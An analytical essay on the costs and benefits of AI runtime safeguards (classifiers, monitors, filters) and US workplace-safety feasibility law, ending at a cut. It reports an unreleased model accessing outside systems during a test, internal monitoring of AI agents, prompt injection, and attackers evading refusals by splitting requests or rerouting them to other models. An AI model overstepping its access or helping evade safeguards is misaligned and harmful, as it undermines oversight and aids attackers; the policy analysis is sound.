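### Safety's share of computing

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes computing allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and includes figures for Anthropic's own allocation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the document, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research.

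News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures, so only the 6% figure is safe to use. IT之家 describes the 12% as safety's share of the computing used for research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all research computing that goes to research carried out by AI.

The 6% figure leaves out the computing that runs safety classifiers, which any rule on runtime safeguards would address. A company that devotes 1% of its research computing to safety could therefore run excellent filters while one that devotes 6% runs none. The figure also leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, and Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. The data cover one week at one company, so they can't show a trend.

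The same report describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. In August, a real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 20,000. Other systems flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. No one orders Anthropic to check on this scale, but it has a strong reason to do so because its own systems are the first thing a misbehaving agent could damage.

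### What other developers do

OpenAI also uses a cascade to guard against biological misuse. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second, reasoning model checks whether the answer falls into a dangerous category. Google's probes for Gemini work on the same principle. The major developers with paid services seem to have adopted similar designs without any rule requiring them, though their thresholds may not be equally strict.

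OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its voluntary policy on severe risks, forbids deploying a model whose dangerous capabilities are rated "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, says that some of the company's internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Because those practices are voluntary, OpenAI can withdraw them.

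The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also says that OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that a filter prevents less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for a more careful one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

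Anthropic's cyber filter depends on rivals in a similar way, though less visibly. The company aims to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow the rest. Its scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same comparison. A jailbreak that made a model reveal Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would not count today, when every scanner finds it. As other companies release stronger models, fewer things are worth blocking. This is sensible if attackers can use the other models, but it also means that no single company controls how strict its filter is.

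Open-weight developers give up the most control because anyone can run their models without a filter. When Anthropic tested the technique behind the June intervention, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

Companies sometimes accept larger sacrifices. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause came after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test.

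It's hard to generalise from these cases because companies decide what to disclose. They have good reason to publicise heavy spending on safeguards and to keep quiet if they spend almost nothing, so the public record probably makes the industry look more careful than it is.

### Why a company may spend too little

Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harms. Take the nerve-agent filter from the first section, which costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. For society as a whole, the filter is worth buying if the yearly risk of an attack is above 0.4%. Now suppose that the company would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own loss would be $500 million, so its break-even risk is

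20 million ÷ (0.5 × 500 million) = 8% a year

If the true risk is 1%, the filter prevents $50 million of expected damage a year at a cost of $20 million, but saves the company only $2.5 million. A company that cared only about profit would leave the filter out.

Competition can make this worse. Suppose a strict filter would also drive away customers worth $30 million a year, because they can switch to a rival without one. The filter would then cost the company $50 million. If the rival had to run the same filter, most of those customers would have no reason to switch, and the cost would fall back towards $20 million. A company might therefore sincerely support a rule requiring a safeguard that it wouldn't adopt alone.

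Anthropic accepted complaints and a weaker product with Fable 5, which seems to be a counterexample, but users who disliked the filter had no stronger public model to move to, at least on one independent ranking. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Fable 5 first even with fallbacks switched on, four points ahead of the next-best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. A developer in third place, with several close competitors, would lose more customers by being equally strict.

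This argument is incomplete, because companies don't bear all the harm from false refusals either. If blocking a biologist delays a drug by two years, patients lose far more than Anthropic loses in subscription fees. A company that worries a lot about scandal might therefore block too much harmless research while still spending too little on stopping determined attackers. Externalities explain why a company's choices are likely to be wrong for society, but not always whether its safeguards will be too strict or too weak.

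### Reputation, liability and customers

A disaster traced to a company's model would ruin its reputation, particularly if it markets itself as more careful than its competitors, and would bring lawsuits. Both risks increase the share of the harm that the company expects to bear. To win, though, victims would have to show that the model's answer contributed to the attack, which is difficult if the attacker also used textbooks and other models. Even if they won, they couldn't collect more than the company and its insurers can pay. If that limit is $2 billion and an attack does $10 billion of damage, the prospect of being sued gives the company no reason to care about the other $8 billion.

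Governments can also act without a specific rule on safeguards. The June intervention kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, a heavy commercial penalty for a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. Any developer that saw this has a reason to make its filters stricter than its customers would like, so its later choices about safeguards are not purely voluntary.

Business customers also demand safeguards, but mainly ones that protect themselves. For instance, they worry about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page take control of an agent and make it leak the customer's files. A developer that prevents this has a better product to sell. Businesses have less reason to pay for weapons filters, which protect other people. Some opposed log retention because it conflicted with their own promises of confidentiality.

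Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked for binding rules. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Until Congress acts, it is supporting state bills, including a California bill on safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Companies might ask for such rules because they fear being undercut by less careful rivals, but large companies could also want them because they can spread the cost of compliance over billions of requests and know that smaller competitors can't.

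## How much harm do runtime safeguards prevent?

Anthropic tests its weapons filter by counting how often attackers get a forbidden answer out of the model. Such an answer adds to harm only if somebody wants to use it, finds the materials, avoids arrest and succeeds where they would otherwise have failed. A regulator who wants to know how many harms the filter prevents therefore has to estimate how likely those conditions are, as well as how much the filter lowers the jailbreak rate.

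### From a blocked answer to a prevented harm

The harm that a safeguard prevents in a year is a product of five quantities:

harm prevented = attackers × chance the unguarded model would help × chance the safeguard stops it × extra chance of success × size of the harm

The number of attackers is the number of users multiplied by the share with harmful aims. An attacker's extra chance of success is their chance with the model's help minus their chance by other means, such as textbooks or another company's model.

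Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million users, ten of whom want to do serious damage. Without a safeguard, the model would help half of them. The safeguard stops 90% of that help, which would otherwise raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. If a successful attack does $1 billion of damage, the safeguard prevents 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 × $1 billion, or $90 million of expected damage a year. An improved safeguard that stops 95% of the help halves the jailbreak rate, from 10% to 5%, but prevents only $5 million more damage. If the help doesn't change the attackers' chance of success, neither safeguard prevents any damage.

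Jailbreak tests measure only how often a safeguard blocks harmful help, and many report the share of attempts blocked rather than the share of attackers stopped. If 4.4% of prompts get past a filter and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 prompts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts resemble each other and a company can ban an account after the first few. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak, people who could never have found it themselves can use it.

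### Cases of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May, its biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks of fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had set it up to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the research continued.

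The filter didn't stop the research, but it prompted the investigation, a benefit that jailbreak rates don't measure. It's also unclear how much harm a perfect filter would have prevented, because Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and similar work could lead to a vaccine.

In another case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two older, weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help the researcher got, over several weeks and thousands of messages, was mainly clerical.

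The safeguards did worse against hackers. A French-speaking activist used stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call a model, to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. An Iranian developer of surveillance software found that Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the work was split into small, innocent-looking pieces. In a dating fraud that reached at least 25,000 people, the instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play, so no single exchange revealed the deception.

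These cases show that attackers want the help and that some get it. They can't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented, because Anthropic selected the most notable cases and can only report what it detected. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But one attacker may hold several accounts, and some banned accounts may never have been used to harm anyone.

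Banning an account doesn't always end the activity. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban didn't affect the finished system, which runs on a local model. *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity director, is therefore too generous in calling it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted every case.

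Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from one distillation case. Strong filters may be the reason, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended.

### How much AI help raises an attacker's chances

The best evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

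The comparison was four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of the AI group also got that far. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

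AI helped far more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that more practised users could get better results.

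Exam scores can overstate what a novice will manage in the laboratory with a model's help. According to a METR post by one of the trial's authors (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. Yet novices with models of that generation did not finish the laboratory work more often than novices without them.

The 1.4-fold estimate is probably too low for current models, which are much stronger. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can increasingly run biological design software themselves, whereas older models could only explain how to use it. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but says it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

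A gain in the laboratory does not lead to an equal rise in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the expected deaths per year from one threat, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. It multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the shares who could make a virus, would escape detection and would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

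Righetti next supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1%, because Righetti assumes that graduates are less likely to try than trained biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

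The last figure has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers put the rise in epidemic risk at 0.1% to 0.6%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert estimate of the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can check these numbers against past attacks of this kind, because there have been none. Righetti's scenario also assumes no safeguards and much more help than Hong and colleagues found in 2025. It describes how much risk there might be to remove, and a single company's filter would remove only part of it.

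### When attackers can switch models

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, 3% with the best open-weight model and 4% with the strongest commercial model. A perfect filter on the commercial model lowers the attacker's chance from 4% to 3%, which removes one of the three percentage points of risk that AI added. If the open-weight model catches up with the commercial one, the filter no longer reduces the risk.

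The misuse cases include several examples of this displacement. The chikungunya platform rerouted its blocked requests, and a Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The bird flu researcher also switched, but to much less useful models, so in that case the filter did block most of the help the researcher would otherwise have had.

Some attackers clearly think the alternatives are worse. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. All the attempts to reach the model failed. Few people would go to that trouble if a free download were just as good. (Thefts of ordinary API keys are weaker evidence, because a stolen key also provides free computing and hides the thief behind a paying customer.)

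Displacement also makes one company's filter look less valuable than it might be as part of a rule. If three companies offer equally capable models, filtering one or two achieves little because attackers move to the third. Filtering the third as well then prevents nearly all the harm. No company can achieve that alone, but a rule covering all three could, provided no open-weight model is equally capable.

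The usual reply to the displacement argument is that the strongest models are some months ahead of the open-weight ones, and that delaying attackers has value. If the lead is nine months, a filter on today's best model protects people for nine months. When a better model replaces it, a filter on that one protects them from the new abilities. As long as the lead lasts and companies keep filtering their best models, attackers stay about nine months behind.

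Defenders can use that time to repair software, improve the screening of DNA orders or develop vaccines. Even if they do nothing, fewer attacks happen in the meantime. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. A filter that halved this for nine months would prevent 4,500 expected deaths (12,000 × 0.5 × 0.75). It would prevent fewer if attackers waited until the nine months were over, though some would lose interest or be caught first.

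Distillation can shorten the lead. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained on copied exchanges can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges hardly mention those subjects, but doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. A filter against distillation therefore also helps preserve the value of the weapons filter.

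### The break-even calculation

For a safeguard with yearly cost C that removes a fraction r of the risk of an event doing harm L, the break-even risk is

C ÷ (r × L)

Displacement lowers r, and any harm the filter causes lowers it too, for example when the filter stops a security engineer from finding a flaw before a criminal does.

If a company spends $2 billion a year on computing to answer 40 billion requests, each request costs 5 cents. A safeguard with 1% overhead would cost the company $20 million a year, and one with 24% overhead, roughly that of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, would cost $480 million.

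Break-ins in which criminals steal a company's data are an example of a frequent, moderate harm. Because they happen many times a year, the formula gives a number of events instead of a probability. If each break-in does $5 million of damage, and the filter prevents one in five of those that criminals would otherwise carry out with the model's help, then at 1% overhead the filter pays for itself if there would otherwise be more than 20 such break-ins a year. At 24% overhead, there would have to be more than 480.

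Righetti's epidemic scenario, an example of a rare catastrophe, involves 2.5 million deaths. At $8.75 million per life, the harm is about $22 trillion. We assume that the filter removes 10% of the risk.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Break-ins needed per year | Yearly probability of an epidemic needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% overhead: $20 million | 20 | 0.0009% (1 in 109,000) |
| 24% overhead: $480 million | 480 | 0.022% (1 in 4,600) |
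| 1% overhead plus false refusals: $220 million | 220 | 0.010% (1 in 10,000) |

The size of the overhead could be decisive for the break-ins. A single activist got into 14 organisations, so 20 break-ins a year through a popular model seems plausible, but it would be much harder to show that there are 480. The overhead hardly matters for the epidemic, because even Righetti's estimate of the risk without any AI help, 0.15% a year, is about seven times the threshold at 24% overhead.

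The weak point of the epidemic calculation is r. If the yearly risk is 1%, the more expensive filter needs to remove only about 0.2% of that risk to be worthwhile. A filter could still fail to remove even that much if attackers get equally good help elsewhere, or if the model's help doesn't improve their chances.

False refusals can easily cost more than computing. With 1% overhead, the filter uses a twentieth of a cent of computing per request. If it wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests, the two costs are equal when each false refusal costs the user $1, perhaps two minutes of working time. For a broader filter that wrongly refuses 0.5%, they are equal when each false refusal costs 10 cents. The table's last row shows the broader filter with a cost of $1 per false refusal, and refusals account for $200 million of the $220 million. With 24% overhead and the same refusals, computing would be the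 larger cost.

An average of $1 could be far too low for a biology filter. If blocked research delayed treatments enough to cause 23 more deaths a year, that would add another $200 million. A regulator who counts the lives a filter saves must also count any deaths it causes, though both numbers are very uncertain.

### Putting a value on lives

The $8.75 million is a value of a statistical life, which Righetti took from a 2022 US Federal Emergency Management Agency document. Regulators derive these values from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $8.75 million and expect one fewer death among them. The value is this combined payment, not the price of a particular person's life. The method works reasonably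 well for risks like car crashes, which are small for each individual and common enough to measure.

The value of preventing very large harms is hard to estimate. People's willingness to pay for tiny risk reductions may be a poor guide to what a society would give up to avoid millions of deaths. Probabilities have to come from judgement, so experts who disagree by a factor of ten can't settle the question with last year's records. The result also depends heavily on the worst cases. The main sources on past epidemics that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but only 0.4 to 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

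Almost any safeguard passes a cost-benefit test if the harm it might prevent is large enough. Eight billion lives, valued at $8.75 million each, come to $70 quadrillion. A $480 million filter that removed 1% of the risk of losing them all would be worthwhile if that risk were above about 1 in 1.5 million a year. Nobody can tell a risk of that size from one ten times smaller. The same calculation would justify thousands of other precautions, including some that don't work, so a regulator still needs evidence about r and a way to choose between precautions.

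### How much economists would spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that value could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In a fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

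One per cent of US GDP is around $300 billion, about 600 times the filter's $480 million cost. But Jones's estimate covers all efforts to keep AI from wiping out humanity, and a weapons filter may do little about most of the ways that could happen. The estimate supports spending only on safeguards that reduce the risk.

The inputs are also open to challenge. A press account in DT Next calls the extinction probabilities that Jones collected "estimates, or guesstimates", and Jones admits to first thinking the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". The Covid comparison is limited because a country's sacrifices in an emergency weren't necessarily worth making, and because people could count Covid deaths as they happened, whereas the risk of extinction from AI is a forecast.

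In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They advise democratic governments not to base the case on the value of all future generations, because that argument would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

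## What does "feasible" mean in workplace safety law?

To use the break-even calculation, a regulator needs some idea of how much risk a safeguard removes. US law on toxic substances at work requires less information about this because it sets a feasibility standard. Many of the costs it imposes recur for as long as a factory operates, much like the computing costs of an AI filter, because employers have to run ventilation, test the air and check workers' health.

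The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor, when regulating toxic materials, to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a working life of regular exposure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes the standards. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1981, one senator had feared that an earlier draft, taken literally, could close every business in the country. Congress settled on "to the extent feasible" to make clear that it wasn't demanding absolute safety. Congress also knew that the Act would be expensive. According to a Senate report, careless employers often undercut careful ones, and many firms could not afford to invest in safety unless their competitors had to do the same.

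Congress did not define "feasible". Courts worked out the meaning in lawsuits brought by employers who thought OSHA's standards were too strict and by unions that thought they were too weak.

### Showing a significant risk

In the 1970s, OSHA presumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was safe, so it set each limit as low as industry could achieve. It therefore cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia at high doses, from ten parts per million of air to one. OSHA estimated that about 35,000 employees would breathe less benzene, and that employers would spend about $266 million on equipment, plus running costs of around $200 million in the first year and $34 million in each later year. The initial cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber factories to $82,000 in the part of the oil industry that makes benzene.

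The Supreme Court struck the limit down. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, concluded that OSHA must first show that workers face a significant risk under the existing limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal. OSHA has to show that a significant risk is more likely than not, but it doesn't have to calculate an exact probability, and it can make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them.

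OSHA might have passed this test using the industry's own numbers. One industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000 if the same people stayed throughout, which is half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. But OSHA had never determined whether the risk was significant, because under its cancer policy the question was irrelevant. It later assessed the risk and in 1987 adopted the same limit of one part per million.

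This threshold keeps OSHA from making an industry spend money on trivial risks, but it doesn't determine how far to reduce a significant risk. Stevens left open whether costs had to be proportionate to benefits, and the Court took up that question a year later.

### "Capable of being done"

Byssinosis, or brown lung, is a disease that textile workers get from breathing cotton dust. At first they have trouble breathing on Mondays, after a weekend away from the mill. At worst it disables them permanently, as it had at least 35,000 current and retired American mill workers by the time OSHA issued its cotton dust standard in 1978. The standard allowed 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air in yarn-making, 750 in weaving and 500 in other cotton work.

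In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case, the Supreme Court rejected the textile industry's argument that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The Court gave "feasible" its dictionary meaning, "capable of being done", and reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except those that make protection unachievable. If an industry could achieve 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre but a cost-benefit analysis favoured 1,000, an OSHA that had to pass both tests would always end up at 1,000, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect. The Court also pointed out that Congress said so clearly when it wanted cost-benefit analysis, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which supports projects whose benefits "are in excess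 of the estimated costs".

In a footnote, the Court suggested that the Act might still forbid a wasteful rule, such as one requiring five respirators where one would protect a worker equally well, because another part of the Act requires standards to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate". The Court expressed no view on whether OSHA can compare costs and benefits when deciding which hazards to regulate.

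The feasibility requirement also limited protection. OSHA rejected a union proposal for a limit of 100 micrograms because it thought the industry was technically incapable of meeting it. OSHA expected 12.7% of workers to develop at least mild byssinosis at 200 micrograms, compared with 25% at the 500 micrograms the industry wanted for yarn-making.

OSHA relied on a consultant's study to judge whether the industry could afford the standard. The study examined a stricter proposal, 200 micrograms in every process, at a cost of $2.7 billion. It estimated that yarn-makers would have to raise prices by between 0.22 and 6.25 cents per dollar of sales to keep their usual return on investment, and that consumption of cotton yarn would fall by 1.68%. Some firms would struggle, but the study found no serious threat to the industry as a whole. OSHA estimated that its final, looser standard would cost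 $656.5 million, so it concluded that the industry could afford it. The industry called that estimate unreliable, but it had refused to give OSHA the detailed survey data that would have made the estimate more precise. The Court accepted the figure as the best available.

The exact cost mattered less than it would have in a cost-benefit analysis, where a fourfold error could easily turn a good rule into a bad one. Even if the standard had cost four times as much as OSHA expected, the industry could have survived it, so the standard would still have been feasible.

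### When a safeguard suits only some jobs

A mechanical power press stamps metal between two dies and sometimes crushes an operator's hand. In 1971 OSHA adopted a "no hands in dies" rule. In addition to using guards and devices that keep hands out during the stroke, employers had to arrange the work so that operators never needed to reach between the dies. OSHA revoked the rule three years later. It found that automatic feeding would not work for as many as 47% of press operations, since some parts were too large, too small or too flimsy for a machine to handle. Applying the rule everywhere would also have put many small press shops out of business.

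The unions sued, arguing that Congress had intended that result. Judge Gibbons (1975), in *American Federation of Labor & Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Brennan*, rejected the argument, remarking that "the most certain way to eliminate industrial hazards is to eliminate industry". He held that OSHA could consider both technical obstacles and ruinous costs. He added that employers who face closure will tend to evade a rule, and that an agency can't enforce a rule that most of an industry ignores.

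But OSHA won only in part, because Gibbons sent the decision back for a better explanation. A safeguard that is impossible in 47% of operations may be possible in the other 53%, and OSHA had not explained why it dropped the rule for everyone instead of exempting the difficult jobs. It had also compared the hands-off rule with guards, as if employers had to choose between them, although the original standard required both. It should have compared guards alone with guards plus the hands-off rule, including any new injuries from the feeding machines.

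### Technology that firms don't have yet

OSHA's 1978 standard for airborne lead cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. At least 800,000 workers in more than 40 industries were exposed to lead, from smelting and battery-making to printing, and some of those industries would need equipment they did not have. The D.C. Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1981) upheld most of the standard and set out the test of feasibility that OSHA still applies. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.)

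To show that a limit is technically feasible, OSHA has to prove a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet it in most of its operations. The equipment may already be in use, or it may only have been conceived, as long as firms can refine and install it before the deadline. OSHA can therefore set a limit that no factory has ever reached. It can expect employers to put some effort into finding a method that works, so it doesn't have to identify the exact method itself.

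To show that a standard is economically feasible, OSHA has to make a reasonable estimate of the costs and show that they probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. It can adopt the standard even if this would mean "disaster for some marginal firms". The same court explained why competition matters in an earlier decision on asbestos. A firm that has neglected safety for years may go out of business when it has to catch up, and the Act permits this. But if only a few leading firms could comply quickly, a short deadline might let them take over the whole market, so OSHA may have to give everyone more time.

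The lead standard did this with deadlines of one to ten years, depending on what OSHA thought each industry could do. Until then, employers could use respirators to make up the difference between the lead level in the factory air and the limit.

OSHA's predictions can turn out wrong, so the court also described how an employer can get relief. Once a standard passes the test, courts presume it is feasible, but an employer can try to prove otherwise. It can ask for a temporary exemption of up to three years, or argue in an enforcement case that the limit has proved impossible to meet for a particular job or for the whole industry. Because employers have these options, OSHA doesn't have to prove in advance that every firm can comply in every job. It does need some evidence for each industry, and the D.C. Circuit told OSHA to reconsider feasibility for several industries.

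### The 1% and 10% screen

"Competitive structure" is hard to measure, so OSHA uses a rule of thumb. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a 2016 note in the Harvard Law Review, the agency presumes that an industry can afford a standard if complying costs less than 1% of its revenue and less than 10% of its profit.

In an industry with $1 billion in revenue and $50 million in profit, a standard that costs $8 million a year would take 0.8% of revenue, which is under the first threshold, but 16% of profit, which is over the second. The two thresholds equal the same dollar amount when profit is a tenth of revenue, and the profit threshold is stricter for industries with thinner margins. If an industry makes no profit, any compliance cost exceeds the profit threshold, which is an awkward result for a young industry such as AI.

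When a standard's cost exceeds the screen, OSHA looks more closely at the industry before deciding whether the standard is feasible. In 2006 OSHA issued a standard for hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen that workers breathe in when they weld stainless steel or plate metal. The cost exceeded 1% of revenue in nine industries and 10% of profit in 22. In many of them, the welding or plating was a rare sideline that firms could drop. Six industries depended on chromium, and after studying them in more detail OSHA found that they could bear the cost too. In such studies OSHA considers, for example, whether firms can raise prices without losing many customers, and whether the cost is similar in size to fluctuations the industry has survived before.

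OSHA also makes exceptions for difficult processes while keeping the general exposure limit. The normal limit for chromium in the air is 5 micrograms per cubic metre, but companies that paint aircraft only have to reach 25 through engineering controls. They must then give workers respirators to reduce their exposure to the normal limit. The 1992 cadmium standard has a general limit of 5 micrograms and similar exceptions at 15 and 50. OSHA used the cadmium exceptions for industries in which meeting the general limit through engineering controls alone would have cost 20% of profits or more.

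In all four standards that the Harvard note examines, OSHA set the lowest exposure limit it thought technology could achieve, even though it estimated that many workers would still die. Cost did not keep it from going lower. The table shows OSHA's estimates of deaths under three of the standards, for workers exposed at the new limit for 45 years.

| Substance | Old limit | New limit | Remaining cancer deaths per 1,000 workers |
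|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium | 100 µg/m³ (fumes), 200 µg/m³ (dust) | 5 µg/m³ | 3 to 15 |
| 1,3-butadiene | 1,000 parts per million | 1 part per million | 1.3 to 8.1 |
| Hexavalent chromium | 52 µg/m³ | 5 µg/m³ | 10 to 45 |

These risks are all above the one in a thousand that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. Complying with the butadiene limit would cost no affected industry more than 0.44% of revenue, so the industries could probably have afforded to spend more if OSHA had been able to show that a lower limit was achievable. Unions had asked for a limit one-fifth as high as the one OSHA chose.

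### Why respirators don't count

OSHA judges technical feasibility by engineering controls, such as ventilation and enclosed machinery, and by working methods, such as vacuuming dust instead of sweeping it. It does not count respirators, although they would often make a lower limit achievable. For chromium, OSHA originally proposed a limit of 1 microgram, at which 9.5% of exposed employees would have had to wear respirators. It rejected that limit as infeasible, and the limit is instead 5 micrograms, at which 3.5% have to wear them.

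Engineering controls are preferable to respirators, which make it harder to see, hear, move and breathe, fit some faces badly, and shift the burden of protection from the employer to the worker. In 2009 a federal appeals court accepted the exclusion because OSHA uses respirators only as a supplement or for short periods.

The Harvard note disputes this argument because some of OSHA's own standards make workers in certain jobs wear respirators permanently. It also points out that OSHA never explained why 3.5% of employees in respirators is feasible and 9.5% isn't. OSHA estimated that halving its 2016 limit for silica dust would have prevented another 295 deaths a year, but it rejected the lower limit because most of the work would have required respirators most of the time. The note proposes that OSHA weigh the deaths respirators would prevent against the harm they do to wearers.

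That seems better than leaving them out altogether. It would also involve some balancing, though of one health risk against another rather than of health against money. OSHA arguably does some balancing already when it decides that a respirator's drawbacks make it "infeasible", since workers plainly can wear one.

OSHA must support its findings with evidence, which also makes its standards more modest than the courts would allow. The D.C. Circuit lets the agency require technology that nobody uses yet, but OSHA's evidence comes mostly from factory visits and surveys of current practice, so it usually requires equipment that some firms in the industry already have. Collecting the evidence is slow. Between 1981 and 2010 OSHA issued only 23 health standards, which took more than six years each on average, and hundreds of its exposure limits date from its first year.

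### Forecast costs and actual costs

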